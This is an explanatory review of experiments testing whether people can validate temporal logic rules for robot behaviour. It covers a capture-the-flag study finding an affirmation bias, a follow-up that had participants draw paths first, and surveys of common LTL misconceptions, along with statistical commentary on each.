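In an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults whether a robot team obeying a given STL rule would always win a simple game. They published the experiment in the same 2023 paper as their count of interpretability claims. To their knowledge, nobody had previously asked people to validate a temporal logic rule for both safety (nothing bad happens) and liveness (the wanted thing does happen). The earlier studies they found on how people read formal rules had tested only people with some training in formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify and check systems.

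### The game and the three answers

Each question showed a grid for a game of capture the flag and a rule for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid the red agents, reach a flag and bring it back to the home region. The red agents never moved, and some grids had none.

A small change to the rule or the setup can change which of the three answers is right, as in this invented example. Suppose the flag is 12 steps from home and a red agent stands near the direct route. The rule requires blue to be at the flag at some step from 0 to 20, be at home at some step from 20 to 30, and never go near the red agent. Every plan that obeys this rule wins, so the right answer is "valid". Without the last requirement, some plans run into the red agent, so the rule is invalid because blue can lose. Many plans still win, though, and a reader is likely to think of those first. If the rule keeps all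 three requirements but the flag is 25 steps away, blue can't reach it in time, so the rule is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.

Siu and colleagues prepared 60 such cases, half with valid rules and half with invalid ones. The two kinds of invalid rule did not appear equally often. Each participant judged 30 randomly drawn cases and rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident".

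### The participants and their preparation

Most participants came from MIT's pool of volunteers for behavioral research, which draws on the general public. To find experts, Siu and colleagues also emailed formal methods research groups other than their own.

Participants rated their familiarity with logic, mathematics and AI, and explained their ratings in their own words. A few thought that doing everyday arithmetic amounted to knowing formal logic. Siu and colleagues therefore lowered some ratings and raised none, so that the people they counted as experts probably were experts. After this correction, 13 participants had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for familiarity with formal methods, and 49 had a lower rating.

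Everyone then went through a tutorial on the game, STL notation and how to read decision trees. It included practice questions on the game and on each way of presenting a rule, with feedback after every answer. Participants received $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each correct judgment. Whoever made the most correct judgments received a further $25, for a maximum of $50.

Each question showed its rule as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Siu and colleagues included decision trees because programs that infer STL rules often produce them, and because some machine learning researchers call decision trees "intrinsically interpretable". They measured a rule's complexity by its number of symbols, from 17 to 49, and by how deeply its parts were nested, from two levels to four.

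### How often people were right

Participants gave an average of 13.6 correct answers out of 30 (45%), with a standard deviation of 6.1 (20 percentage points). Siu told MIT News (2023) that performance was "quite terrible".

Participants averaged less than half correct on questions with three possible answers. Guessing evenly among the three would get 33%, and with 62 participants the margin of error on the average is about five points either way, so the group did better than that. But answering "valid" every time, without reading the rules, would get about 50%, which is at the edge of that margin. Someone who ignored the rules, answered "valid" four times in five and split the remaining answers evenly between the other two options would average 45%. So the average alone does not establish that the typical participant understood the rules.

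The spread of scores is better evidence that some did. If everyone had had the same 45% chance on each question, the standard deviation would have been about 2.7 answers, less than half of what Siu and colleagues observed. Participants must have differed considerably in skill or strategy. A participant one standard deviation above the average got nearly 20 of 30 right, which is hard to do without reading the rules. A participant one standard deviation below got seven or eight, fewer than expected from guessing.

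Some of that difference was related to training. Siu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the chance of a correct answer. The factors were age, education, familiarity with formal methods, format, whether the rule was valid, and the two measures of complexity. Familiarity was significant with both the original and the corrected ratings. But the rank correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.279, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. Squaring the correlation suggests that familiarity accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in participants' ranking. Education was significant in the regression but not in a simple rank correlation. Siu and colleagues did not pursue it, because a category such as "master's degree" covers people with very different training.

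A correlation of 0.279 is lower than those found on easier questions. In one experiment in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot gave 40 people who already knew Z, a formal notation for describing software, a short rule of the form "if A then B" and one further fact, then asked which of four conclusions followed. They were right 79% of the time when the material was about colors and shapes, and 90% when it was about realistic systems such as a nuclear reactor or a library database. Their scores correlated at 0.41 with years of experience and 0.45 with self-rated expertise. Each question required a single inference, whereas a reader judging a whole rule in the capture-the-flag game had to combine many inferences and decide which ones to attempt.

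### Mostly right on correct rules, mostly wrong on dangerous ones

Participants gave more correct than incorrect answers about valid rules, but mostly incorrect answers about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues report both gaps as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among people. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. For valid rules, d was 0.82 in favor of correct answers, and for rules that allowed a loss, it was 1.12 in favor of incorrect ones (reported as −1.12).

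Participants judged 45% of all rules correctly and more than 50% of the valid ones. Since valid and invalid rules were equally common, they must have judged fewer than about 41% of the invalid rules correctly. Invalid rules matter most for validation, because a reviewer's job is to catch them.

The participants were mostly right on valid rules and mostly wrong on dangerous ones, as would happen if they leaned toward the answer "valid" whatever the rule. Someone guessing among the three answers would be wrong two-thirds of the time on both kinds, so the evidence of bias is the difference between them. Siu and colleagues call the tendency to answer "valid" an affirmation bias. They found a similar tendency when they reanalyzed Greenman and colleagues' data on people deciding whether single traces satisfied LTL rules.

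The three-way scoring makes it a little harder to tell how often participants would have let a dangerous rule through. A participant who saw that something was wrong with a rule, but said that no plan could satisfy it when in fact some plans lost, scored the same as one who approved it, even though the first would have kept the dangerous rule off the robot. The share of dangerous rules that participants would have let through is therefore somewhat lower than the share they got wrong. Siu and colleagues report how often people were right on each kind of rule and how often they gave each answer overall, but not which wrong answers they gave to each kind of rule.

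### Why people might lean toward "valid"

Siu and colleagues connect the affirmation bias to findings in psychology. People take longer to process negative information than positive information, and they tend to avoid mental effort, which makes it easier to conclude that nothing is wrong. People also tend to prefer the status quo. Siu and colleagues add that the same biases turned up in studies of people validating rules in Z, citing Rick Vinter's thesis.

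The link to Z is looser than that suggests. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) reports that people reason differently about a rule depending on whether it affirms or negates its logical terms. That effect concerns the wording inside a rule, whereas the capture-the-flag participants leaned toward one verdict on the rule as a whole. In their experiment on "if A then B" rules, Vinter and colleagues found that people handled negated conclusions differently from affirmative ones, but found no bias toward affirmative premises. These findings don't count against an affirmation bias in judging whole rules, but they give it little independent support.

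As a second explanation, Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have been satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first option that seems good enough. A participant would find one plan that obeys the rule and wins, then answer "valid" without checking whether another plan that obeys the rule loses.

Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, describe similar behavior in preliminary experiments on formal specifications. People often departed from logic and settled for rules of thumb and what was probable. A person who judges by what is probable will approve a rule under which the robot usually wins.

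The two explanations predict different responses to rules that no plan can satisfy. A satisficer would look for a winning plan, find none and have a reason to reject the rule, while someone who leans toward answering "valid" would approve it anyway. Siu and colleagues take the especially high error rate on rules that allowed a loss as a hint of satisficing, which fits because finding one winning plan under such a rule can lead someone to approve it wrongly. They report no corresponding test for rules that no plan can satisfy, which would have been the more direct comparison.

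Participants may also have misread the question. In most games a team tries to win, so a reader might assume that blue would choose a winning plan over a losing one. On that reading, "eventually get the flag home" is a fine rule, because blue will do whatever else winning requires. A robot planner doesn't aim to win unless somebody gives it that goal. The tutorial and practice questions should have corrected this misreading, but the habit is hard to drop over 30 questions.

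Santamaria, Byrne and Espino, in *Counterexample Availability*, ask whether people fail to look for counterexamples because they can't hold enough possibilities in mind or because they decide that a merely possible conclusion is good enough for their purposes. Clearer instructions or higher pay might help if people are making a decision, but if memory is the limit, reviewers will need something to produce the losing plans for them. To get around both problems, Siu and colleagues propose showing reviewers example behaviors next to the rule, or showing them several rules at once and asking which one is right instead of asking them to affirm or reject a single rule.

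### Confidence

Participants rated their confidence after each answer, and Siu and colleagues compared each person's average confidence when right with their average when wrong. People were slightly more confident when right. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (d = 0.09), and Siu and colleagues call it operationally negligible. A supervisor who knew only how confident a reviewer felt would learn almost nothing about whether the approval was correct.

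The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues say that the data are consistent with experts being equally confident either way. In their 2024 follow-up, Hurley and colleagues write more strongly that expertise "decouples accuracy from confidence", but 13 people are too few to establish that. Among the other 49 participants, the gap in confidence was small but consistent enough to be significant (p = 0.002). If the 13 had shown the same gap, a test on so few people would usually have missed it. There is firmer evidence that the experts were highly confident while still making many mistakes.

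In other kinds of reasoning, confidence is a better guide. In *Further Tests of the Metacognitive Advantage Model*, Mata found that people who answered reasoning problems wrongly were overconfident, but people who answered correctly were more confident still, because they also knew of a tempting wrong answer. This suggests why confidence might fail as a signal when people judge whole rules, though nobody has tested the explanation on temporal logic. Someone who finds a losing plan knows they have good grounds for rejecting the rule. People who approve a rule, rightly or wrongly, have only failed to find a losing plan, so a correct approval feels the same as a mistaken one.

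### Format and complexity

Siu and colleagues expected people to do better with text or trees than with raw formulas, and better with simple rules than with complex ones. Format had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did the two measures of complexity. Siu told MIT News that accuracy was around 45% whichever format was used.

In questions after the experiment, participants tended to prefer the text, though the differences in their ratings were small. Several wrote that it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out. They disagreed most about the decision tree, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest, or at least easier than the formula. Participants did about equally badly with all three formats, so asking them which they preferred would not have shown a developer which one helps them catch errors.

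The lack of a significant difference between formats does not show that format has no effect. If the formats appeared equally often, each drew about 620 judgments. Assuming for simplicity that all judgments were independent, a sample of that size would detect a true gap of eight percentage points about 80% of the time. The study would almost certainly have detected an increase in accuracy from 45% to 65% with the text format, but it could easily have missed an increase of three points. It could also easily have missed a format that helped beginners and slowed down experts, because the regression estimated a single effect of format for everybody.

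The null result counts against one common explanation of the low scores, that people were struggling with unfamiliar symbols. In their comments, participants blamed the symbols, but the text format had none, and accuracy did not noticeably improve. Siu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar notation can't be the whole difficulty, and this seems right. Even when G is translated as "always", the reader still has to imagine the plans that the rule allows and look for one that loses.

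Presentation may still matter. The experiment compared three layouts of the same logical structure, each showing every condition and threshold, and readers had to work out the consequences themselves. It did not test a short summary of what the rule fails to forbid, or a drawing of the worst plan it allows. When people score close to what they could without reading the rules in every format, the benefit of a better layout may also be hard to detect, because readers get stuck at a later stage. Hurley and colleagues took the result as a reason to drop English text from their own experiment. They also cited evidence that specifications in natural language lead readers to replace logical reasoning with the rules of thumb they use in conversation.

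The finding on complexity is weaker still. The rules ran from 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News that even the longest was no more than a paragraph, much shorter than anything in a real system. Over that narrow range there was a slight trend toward more errors on more complex rules, and Siu and colleagues think stronger factors may have masked a real effect. These results are not enough to predict how well people would do on a rule ten times as long.

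### How far the result reaches

Siu and colleagues urge researchers to stop making the general claim that formal rules are inherently interpretable by people. They think that even the narrower claim, that people trained in the notation can use it to validate systems, lacks good support. They don't apply their figures directly to the validation of real robots. Their study design differs from real validation in several ways, and these differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

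The researchers wrote the scenarios for the experiment, and no program inferred the rules from demonstrations. This probably made the task easier, because each condition in the rules referred to something visible on the grid, such as a flag or a red agent, unlike the thresholds in the inferred pedestrian rule. The mistakes may also be of a different kind. An inferred rule already fits the person's demonstrations, so its faults will lie in behavior the person never showed, which may be harder to think of than a red agent drawn on the grid. On the other hand, someone who has just demonstrated a task several times knows it well, whereas the participants were seeing each grid for the first time.

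Participants worked from an assigned goal rather than their own intent, so they had to learn what counted as winning and then apply it. Hurley and colleagues, who also stipulated the goal, argue that if people can't validate a rule against such a simple intent, they are likely to do worse with harder ones. This is plausible but not certain, because people may judge their own wishes more easily than an assigned goal. For example, someone who doesn't want a wet, slippery cup on the counter can remember that without a tutorial. Yet people also forget to consider things they care about, and the capture-the-flag instructions avoided this problem by stating every winning condition at the start.

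The only overly strict rules participants saw were ones that no plan could satisfy. A rule that forced blue to take a needlessly long way home counted as valid as long as every permitted plan won. The experiment therefore measured whether people notice rules that allow too much or allow nothing, but not whether they notice a rule that forbids things they would have wanted. Judging whether a rule matches an intent in both directions is harder, and 45% may overstate people's ability to do it. A participant who rejected a valid rule for being too restrictive would also have been marked wrong, though a real user might reasonably make the same complaint.

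All of the participants, including the experts, were new to this kind of checking. Siu and colleagues point out that people who work on formal methods mostly write rules or prove things about them, and rarely judge by hand whether a rule captures a goal. They suspect that practice in finding ways to break rules may matter more than practice in constructing them, and suggest looking to the training of auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers. Hurley and colleagues answer the objection about novices by saying that expertise raised accuracy only slightly in the 2023 study. But that result comes from 13 people whose expertise was in a related skill, and it doesn't show how well somebody would do after a year of validating rules with regular feedback. In the Z experiments, people with more experience did clearly better, though on much smaller questions.

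Participants also did not know how often the rules would be right. Half of them were valid, but a real user would have some sense of the program's reliability from earlier rules. That could make people more or less watchful, and Siu and colleagues leave open how it would interact with the affirmation bias. Where most rules are right, a tendency to approve them causes few errors overall but makes people more likely to accept the rare bad rule.

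Participants earned only 67 cents less for each wrong answer, whether they approved a bad rule or rejected a good one. In a hospital or a warehouse, approving a dangerous rule can injure someone, while rejecting a good one usually wastes an afternoon. Real reviewers may therefore look harder for failures than people paid for correct answers. Siu and colleagues suggest testing a version in which participants lose money for mistakes, because people tend to feel losses more than equal gains. Higher stakes would help with satisficing if participants stopped early by choice, but would help less if they kept searching and still could not think of the losing plan.

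## People asked to produce example behaviors before they judge

Reviewers who stop at the first winning plan might do better if the procedure made them continue. Hurley and colleagues tested this in 2024 by requiring some participants to draw paths supporting their answer before they gave it. They took the idea from active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only listening. They cite a 2014 analysis of 225 studies in which active learning improved performance and lowered failure rates in science and engineering courses.

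### The game and the three groups

Each question showed a map and a rule. The blue agent wins if it reaches a green goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red agent, and the red agents never move. Participants said whether the rule was valid and then rated their confidence. Each person judged ten pairs of rules and maps.

The rules described grid positions by column (X) and row (Y). Hurley and colleagues avoided distances because a rule such as "eventually be at the goal, and always stay more than two spaces from any red agent" would be too easy to check. They had dropped English paraphrases but still wrote the operators as words, with time windows such as "from time 0 to time 30", so the rules looked more like the English text in the 2023 experiment than like a raw formula.

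In an invented example, the goal is at column 8, row 3, a red agent stands at column 5, row 5, and blue starts in row 1. The rule is "EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 8 AND Y = 3) AND ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30 (Y ≤ 3)". It is valid because it keeps blue at least two rows from the red agent. If the last number is 4 instead of 3, the rule still allows all the same winning paths, but also one through column 5, row 4, right beside the red agent. To notice this, a reader has to compare that number with the map.

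Fifty-five adults finished the experiment, most of them from the same MIT volunteer pool as in 2023. They earned $15 plus $2 for each correct judgment. Seventeen only judged the rules. Another 18 had to draw paths first, which nobody checked, and 16 had to draw paths while a program checked each one against the rule. The remaining four drew unchecked paths while thinking aloud, and Hurley and colleagues analyzed their results separately.

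To answer "valid," people in the drawing groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule. To answer "invalid," they had to draw one losing path that obeyed it. The checking program rejected any path that broke the rule and gave a hint. After three rejections in a row, a participant could give up on the question and guess, but the guess counted as wrong. Everyone had scratch paper, so some people in the group that only judged may have sketched paths too.

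### Scores and time

| Group | People | Excluded for giving up | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 ± 9 |
| Drew unchecked paths | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 ± 11 |
| Drew checked paths | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 ± 11 |

The figures after "±" are standard deviations, and the accuracy and time columns exclude people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Each group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the groups did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent and raised accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Hurley and colleagues think accuracy of 60 to 70% would be unacceptable in most real uses.

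The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 30 people who drew paths scored about 4.5 points higher on average than the 13 who only judged, with a margin of error of about ten points. Drawing could therefore have lowered accuracy by five points or raised it by nearly 15. With this much variation between people, an experiment would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points.

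Hurley and colleagues report the comparison of the three groups as F(2, 42) = 0.0804, p = 0.453, but these two values don't match. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the chance of seeing an F at least that large if the groups don't really differ. An F of 0.0804 would give a p of about 0.92, while an F of 0.804 would give 0.454, so the published F probably has an extra zero after the decimal point. The error appears in both the July 2024 preprint and the final version, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The 42 also implies that the test covered 45 people, although only 43 remain after the exclusions. Recalculating F from the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes gives about 0.4, with a p of about 0.66. None of these p-values is close to significant, so the conclusion stands.

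The scores also give little evidence that some participants were reliably better than others. If every participant had a 65% chance of answering each of the ten questions correctly, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is what Hurley and colleagues observed. In 2023 the spread was more than twice what luck would produce. Ten questions are too few to measure one person's skill well, which may be why education, science and engineering background, and familiarity with formal methods did not significantly predict accuracy. Hurley and colleagues lowered some participants' self-ratings of familiarity with formal methods, and only seven participants remained above 3 out of 5.

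Among the people who only judged, those with more science and engineering experience tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.60, p = 0.030), but the p-value was above the 0.016 threshold that Hurley and colleagues used to account for running several tests. The relationship looked weaker in the drawing groups. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing may help people with less technical background, but say the group that only judged had too few such people to test this.

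Drawing paths did not make confidence a reliable guide to accuracy either. None of the three groups was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. The group that drew unchecked paths came closest (p = 0.040, against the same threshold of 0.016). People with more science and engineering experience were more confident, and the correlation was stronger on questions they got wrong (0.53) than on those they got right (0.32). Hurley and colleagues write that better performance supports this confidence, but they found no significant link between that experience and accuracy in their own tests.

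### The people who gave up

Hurley and colleagues decided after the experiment which participants had given up, and excluded them. They excluded people who averaged under a minute per question in the group that only judged, or under two minutes in the drawing groups. They also excluded people who drew nonsensical paths of a step or two on at least three questions, or who used the give-up button on at least three.

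Excluding these people makes sense if the aim is to learn how well engaged reviewers do. But a drawing requirement might keep reviewers engaged, and the exclusions remove that benefit from the comparison. Hurley and colleagues excluded four of the 17 people who only judged and one of the 16 whose paths were checked. These numbers are too small to show that checking kept people working, and they don't report accuracy with the excluded people put back.

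Participants' comments afterward were consistent with this. Fourteen people described confusion or frustration, and one called the task "mind boggling". Eight of them had drawn unchecked paths, five had only judged, and one had drawn checked paths. Hurley and colleagues think the program's hints, and the small reward of having a path accepted, made the work more bearable. People who drew unchecked paths had the same added work but weren't told whether they were doing it properly.

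### What people drew

In the group without checking, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate, although every rule could be satisfied. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored whole parts of the rule, and some were too short to be meaningful. In the group with checking, the program rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%. People in that group gave up on only eight of the 160 questions, so most people whose paths were rejected eventually found one that obeyed the rule.

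Hurley and colleagues then compared the paths with the answers. People who answered correctly were more likely than those who answered wrongly to have drawn paths that obeyed the rule when it was valid, and less likely when it was invalid. Both differences were highly significant.

The result for valid rules follows almost automatically from the design. Every path that obeys a valid rule wins, so anyone who calls such a rule invalid and draws a losing path to support that answer must have drawn a path that breaks the rule.

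The result for invalid rules is more informative. Suppose someone reads the version of the invented rule that allows rows up to 4. They draw three paths along the bottom rows that all obey the rule and win, and they call the rule valid. They understood the rule well enough to produce behavior it allows, but they never tried row 4. Hurley and colleagues conclude that understanding a rule's constraints does not translate directly into being able to validate it. They suspect that drawing may even narrow people's attention to the possibilities they happen to draw.

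The same pattern means that people who correctly rejected an invalid rule were less likely to have a sound reason. For instance, someone might send blue straight into the red agent through row 5, which the rule forbids, and answer "invalid". The answer would be scored as correct, but the path doesn't show that the rule is wrong. A developer who received this path as a bug report would look for a fault that isn't there and could easily miss the real one. Accuracy alone therefore somewhat overstates how useful the reviews would have been.

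Requiring participants to draw three winning paths could hardly have prevented a wrong approval, because most bad rules also allow many winning paths. Three random paths allowed by the rule might have included a losing one, but participants had to choose winning paths. A better test would have asked them to try to draw a losing path that the rule allowed before approving the rule. If a program checked each attempt, they would also learn from every rejected path something about what the rule forbids.

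At least one participant worked this way without being told to, and commented afterward, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Six people in all mentioned both avoiding danger and reaching the goal.

The comments are less helpful in explaining what makes a particular rule hard. Four people complained about nested operators, but neither nesting nor length significantly predicted accuracy. Only 32% of answers were correct on the hardest question, whose rule contained a "not", but scores were typical for other rules with a "not" that were the same length or shorter.

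### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

| | Siu and colleagues (2023) | Hurley and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to choose from | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 45% ± 20% | 65% ± 15% |
| Expected from even guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Rules judged per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per rule | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Rule's validity predicted accuracy | Yes | Not significantly |
| Familiarity with formal methods predicted accuracy | Yes | Not significantly |

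The two accuracy figures are on different scales. A common correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options. Under that assumption, participants knew the answer to about 18% of the rules in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The correction is rough because the 2023 participants clearly did not guess evenly.

Other differences between the experiments also favor the 2024 participants. The 2024 question did not ask what kind of fault a rule had, so nobody could lose credit by naming the wrong kind. None of the 2024 rules was impossible to satisfy, which removed one source of mistakes. The 2024 averages leave out people who gave up, while Siu and colleagues report no such exclusions. But the 2024 rules were longer and more deeply nested. These figures are not enough to tell whether people in 2024 were better at judging rules.

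The tendency to approve rules also did not reappear in the 2024 test, where people were not significantly more accurate on valid rules than on invalid ones. This is limited evidence against the 2023 finding, because Hurley and colleagues apparently had only ten cases to compare, while Siu and colleagues had 60. Validity is a property of the rule, so adding participants doesn't help much when there are only a few rules of each kind and some are far harder than others.

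The drawing requirements may also have pushed people toward opposite answers, depending on whether their paths were checked. Without checking, the quickest way to finish a question was to scribble one losing path and answer "invalid". With checking, a losing path had to obey the rule, and for many invalid rules such a path is harder to find than three ordinary winning ones. Pooling the groups could hide a bias in each.

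The path counts are consistent with a lean toward approval in the checked group. The program accepted 398 paths for the 152 questions this group answered without giving up, or about 2.6 per question. If nobody drew more accepted paths than their answer required, about 123 of those answers, or 81%, were "valid". The true share could be much lower, because some people probably drew a winning path or two before they found a losing one. Accuracy broken down by group and by the rule's validity would show whether the group leaned toward approval, but Hurley and colleagues report only that validity had no significant effect overall.

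### Follow-up work and proposals

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The nearest recent study with users, Ye and Yin's *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), tested a different procedure. People read an English restatement of a machine-written STL rule and either accepted it or asked for a correction, for up to ten rounds. They accepted a rule in 72.1% of 280 sessions, but in only 7.5% of the sessions where the weakest of seven language models wrote the rules, so they were willing to keep rejecting rules that were badly wrong. Acceptance doesn't show that a rule was right, however. Ye and Yin also report that experts confirmed 99.2% of 634 accepted rules, but those rules came from a separate audit of the system, not from the user sessions, so the figure doesn't show how often users approved a wrong rule.

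Siu, last author on the 2024 paper, has since worked on a method that relies less on people's ability to put a rule into words. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025), people arrange example boxes, and a program infers packing rules from them, such as "all oranges must touch another orange to the north or south". The rules are spatial and have no time operators. The paper reports benefits from learning rules this way over having people state them directly. Someone still has to validate the inferred rules, so the problem found in the 2024 experiment remains.

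Hurley and colleagues don't consider their result conclusive about active learning. Most of the strong evidence for it comes from courses that last a semester or longer, and studies of single sessions have had mixed results, so they call for experiments over several sessions. They also note that many of their participants were complete novices and that people who know the task well would make more realistic reviewers. Testing such people would require a more concrete task than a grid game.

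Like Siu and colleagues, they propose turning to people trained to find loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers. The proposal fits the path analysis, in which people could follow a rule but didn't think of the behavior that exposed its fault. Neither experiment tested such people.

They propose having a program show reviewers the edge cases, so that reviewers would not have to think of the losing path themselves. Roy and Huang (2026) take a similar approach in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, arguing that constructing counterexamples demands expertise that ordinary users may lack, though they tested it with a simulated user.

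## Tests of how well people read temporal logic

Someone who approves a bad rule may have misread it, or may have understood it but failed to think of the losing path. The capture-the-flag experiments required both skills at once, so their scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from misreading. Surveys led by researchers at Brown University test reading more directly, with very short formulas and no game.

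Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their study, *Little Tricky Logic*, after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though the audience had some knowledge of LTL. To find out how common this was, they tested students and researchers over two years. In reading questions, people put a formula into English, such as "x is always true" for "not F not x". In writing questions, they turned a sentence such as "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row" into a formula. In trace-matching questions, they saw a formula and a trace of five states, the last repeating forever, and decided whether the trace satisfied the formula.

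Ninety students in a 2020 applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, using a program that favored questions on which people disagreed. This reduced the risk that the researchers would test only what they found hard. The researchers picked the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings and gave them to the next year's 57 students (round 2), to 29 researchers who already knew some LTL (round 3), and to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud (round 4).

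| Share of answers that were wrong | Reading | Writing | Trace matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, students | 23% | 47% | at least 12% |
| Round 3, researchers | 15% | 28% | at least 3% |
| Round 4, students | 24% | 47% | at least 14% |

The figures in the trace-matching column are minimums because Greenman and colleagues counted only the misunderstandings they could identify and gave no overall error rate. The counts total 64 of 513 answers in round 2, 4 of 116 in round 3 and 14 of 99 in round 4.

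None of these people were beginners. The students in rounds 2 and 4 had taken lectures on LTL and used it in a lab and in homework, and 22 of the 29 researchers worked at least partly in formal methods. But the tests used questions that had already caused mistakes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for a random set of equally short formulas.

The scoring also has errors in both directions. In round 2, 18 of the formulas marked wrong fit a reasonable reading of the English that the researchers hadn't intended. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must change from off to on. A right answer can also hide a misunderstanding. "Red is on until Green is on" is an acceptable translation of "Red U Green", but it doesn't show whether the reader thinks Red must go off when Green comes on.

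Reviewers of machine-inferred rules mostly need to read them, so the lower error rates in the reading column apply when a reviewer simply approves a rule. The writing column also matters if the reviewer rejects a rule and repairs it by hand. More than a quarter of the researchers' formulas for one-sentence requirements were wrong, so a repaired formula needs checking too.

### Five misconceptions

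A misconception is a stable wrong belief about what an operator means, unlike a slip such as a misclick. Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into eleven categories. Two of the researchers separately labelled a final set of 28 formulas and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The spoken explanations in round 4 helped the researchers tell misconceptions from slips.

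Five of the categories matter most to a reviewer. The formulas and traces below are invented, mostly based on the cup example, and the last state in each trace repeats forever.

| Misconception | Formula | Mistaken reading | Trace that exposes it | Does the formula allow the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak until | (not *wet*) U *deliver* | Stay dry until delivery, if there ever is one | {}, {}, {}, … | No |
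| Exclusive until | *motor* U *arrived* | The motor runs until arrival and then stops | {motor}, {motor}, {motor, arrived}, … | Yes |
| Missing "always" | *request* → F *response* | Every request gets a response | {}, {request}, {}, … | Yes |
| Missing "eventually" | *deliver* | The robot delivers at some point | {}, {deliver}, {}, … | No |
| Wrong step | ((not *wet*) U *deliver*) and (F *charger*) | Deliver without getting wet, then go back to the charger | {charger}, {}, {deliver}, {}, … | Yes |

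The most common misconception in trace matching was weak until, which means accepting traces where the condition after "until" never becomes true. Half of the students in round 2, nine of the 11 in round 4 and two researchers showed it. English usage makes this mistake easy to make, because someone who says "don't go in until I call you" isn't promising to call.

The exclusive reading of "until" also comes partly from English. *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, compares "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" with "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". A robot that stays docked after its battery is full seems to comply with the first sentence, but one that leaves its motor running after it arrives seems to violate the second. The operator U has only the first, more permissive meaning.

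People who make the missing "always" error treat a formula about the first step as if it applied at every step. This was the most common writing error, with 47 cases in round 2, and it appeared at least once on every writing question. Specialists also made it when reading. In round 3, four researchers read "Red → X X X Red" as a rule about every step, but it requires only that if Red is on at the first step, it is on again three steps later. About 17 researchers would have seen this formula, since each got three of the five reading questions at random.

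Readers who make the missing "eventually" error believe that a bare statement can come true later. One question in round 2 paired the formula "Red" with a trace in which the red light was off in the first state and on in every later state. The trace does not satisfy the formula, which concerns only the first state. This misunderstanding accounted for 12 of the matching errors in round 2, two in round 4, and none among the researchers.

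People make wrong-step errors when they apply a correct condition at the wrong time step. Some people read "x and y" as "x and then y", or thought that the y in "if x then y" applied to the next step. The robot in the table starts at its charger, so "eventually at the charger" is already true before it moves. To require a return, the formula must put that condition inside the "until": (not *wet*) U (*deliver* and F *charger*).

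The last column of the table shows whether each misconception makes a formula seem stricter or looser than it is. Exclusive until, a missing "always" and a wrong step make it seem stricter, so a reviewer who holds one of them may approve a rule that is too loose. Weak until and a missing "eventually" make it seem looser. For example, someone who wants a robot to stay out of a hospital room until a nurse gives permission might approve "(not *enter*) U *permission*" without noticing that the robot violates this rule if no nurse ever gives permission.

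One error in the dangerous group is common even among specialists. When asked for a formula meaning "the red light is on in exactly one state", people wrote F(*red* and X G not *red*), which means that red is on at some point and off forever afterward. The trace {red}, {}, {red}, {}, … satisfies this formula even though red is on in two states. Writers seem to assume that "eventually" refers to the first time red is on. Four answers from researchers in round 3 made this assumption, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

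Replacing symbols with words can cause new errors. The students in round 2 used the tool Electrum, which wrote the "next" operator as "after". Some of them wrote "Red after (not Red)", meaning that red is on and then off. Electrum treated the space between "Red" and "after" as "and", and accepted a formula with a different meaning without warning. The board that maintains Alloy, the modeling language on which Electrum builds, agreed to change the language so that such formulas produce an error. The next class used the name "next_state", which seemed to help.

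### Specialists, students and novices

Their 2024 study gave similar questions to five more groups. The first three groups in the table worked mainly on the finite version of LTL, in which traces end, and the last two on the standard version.

| Share of answers that were wrong | People | Trace matching | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students after a lecture on finite traces, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
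| Students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a specialist symposium | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Novices with only a textbook | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same class after a lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

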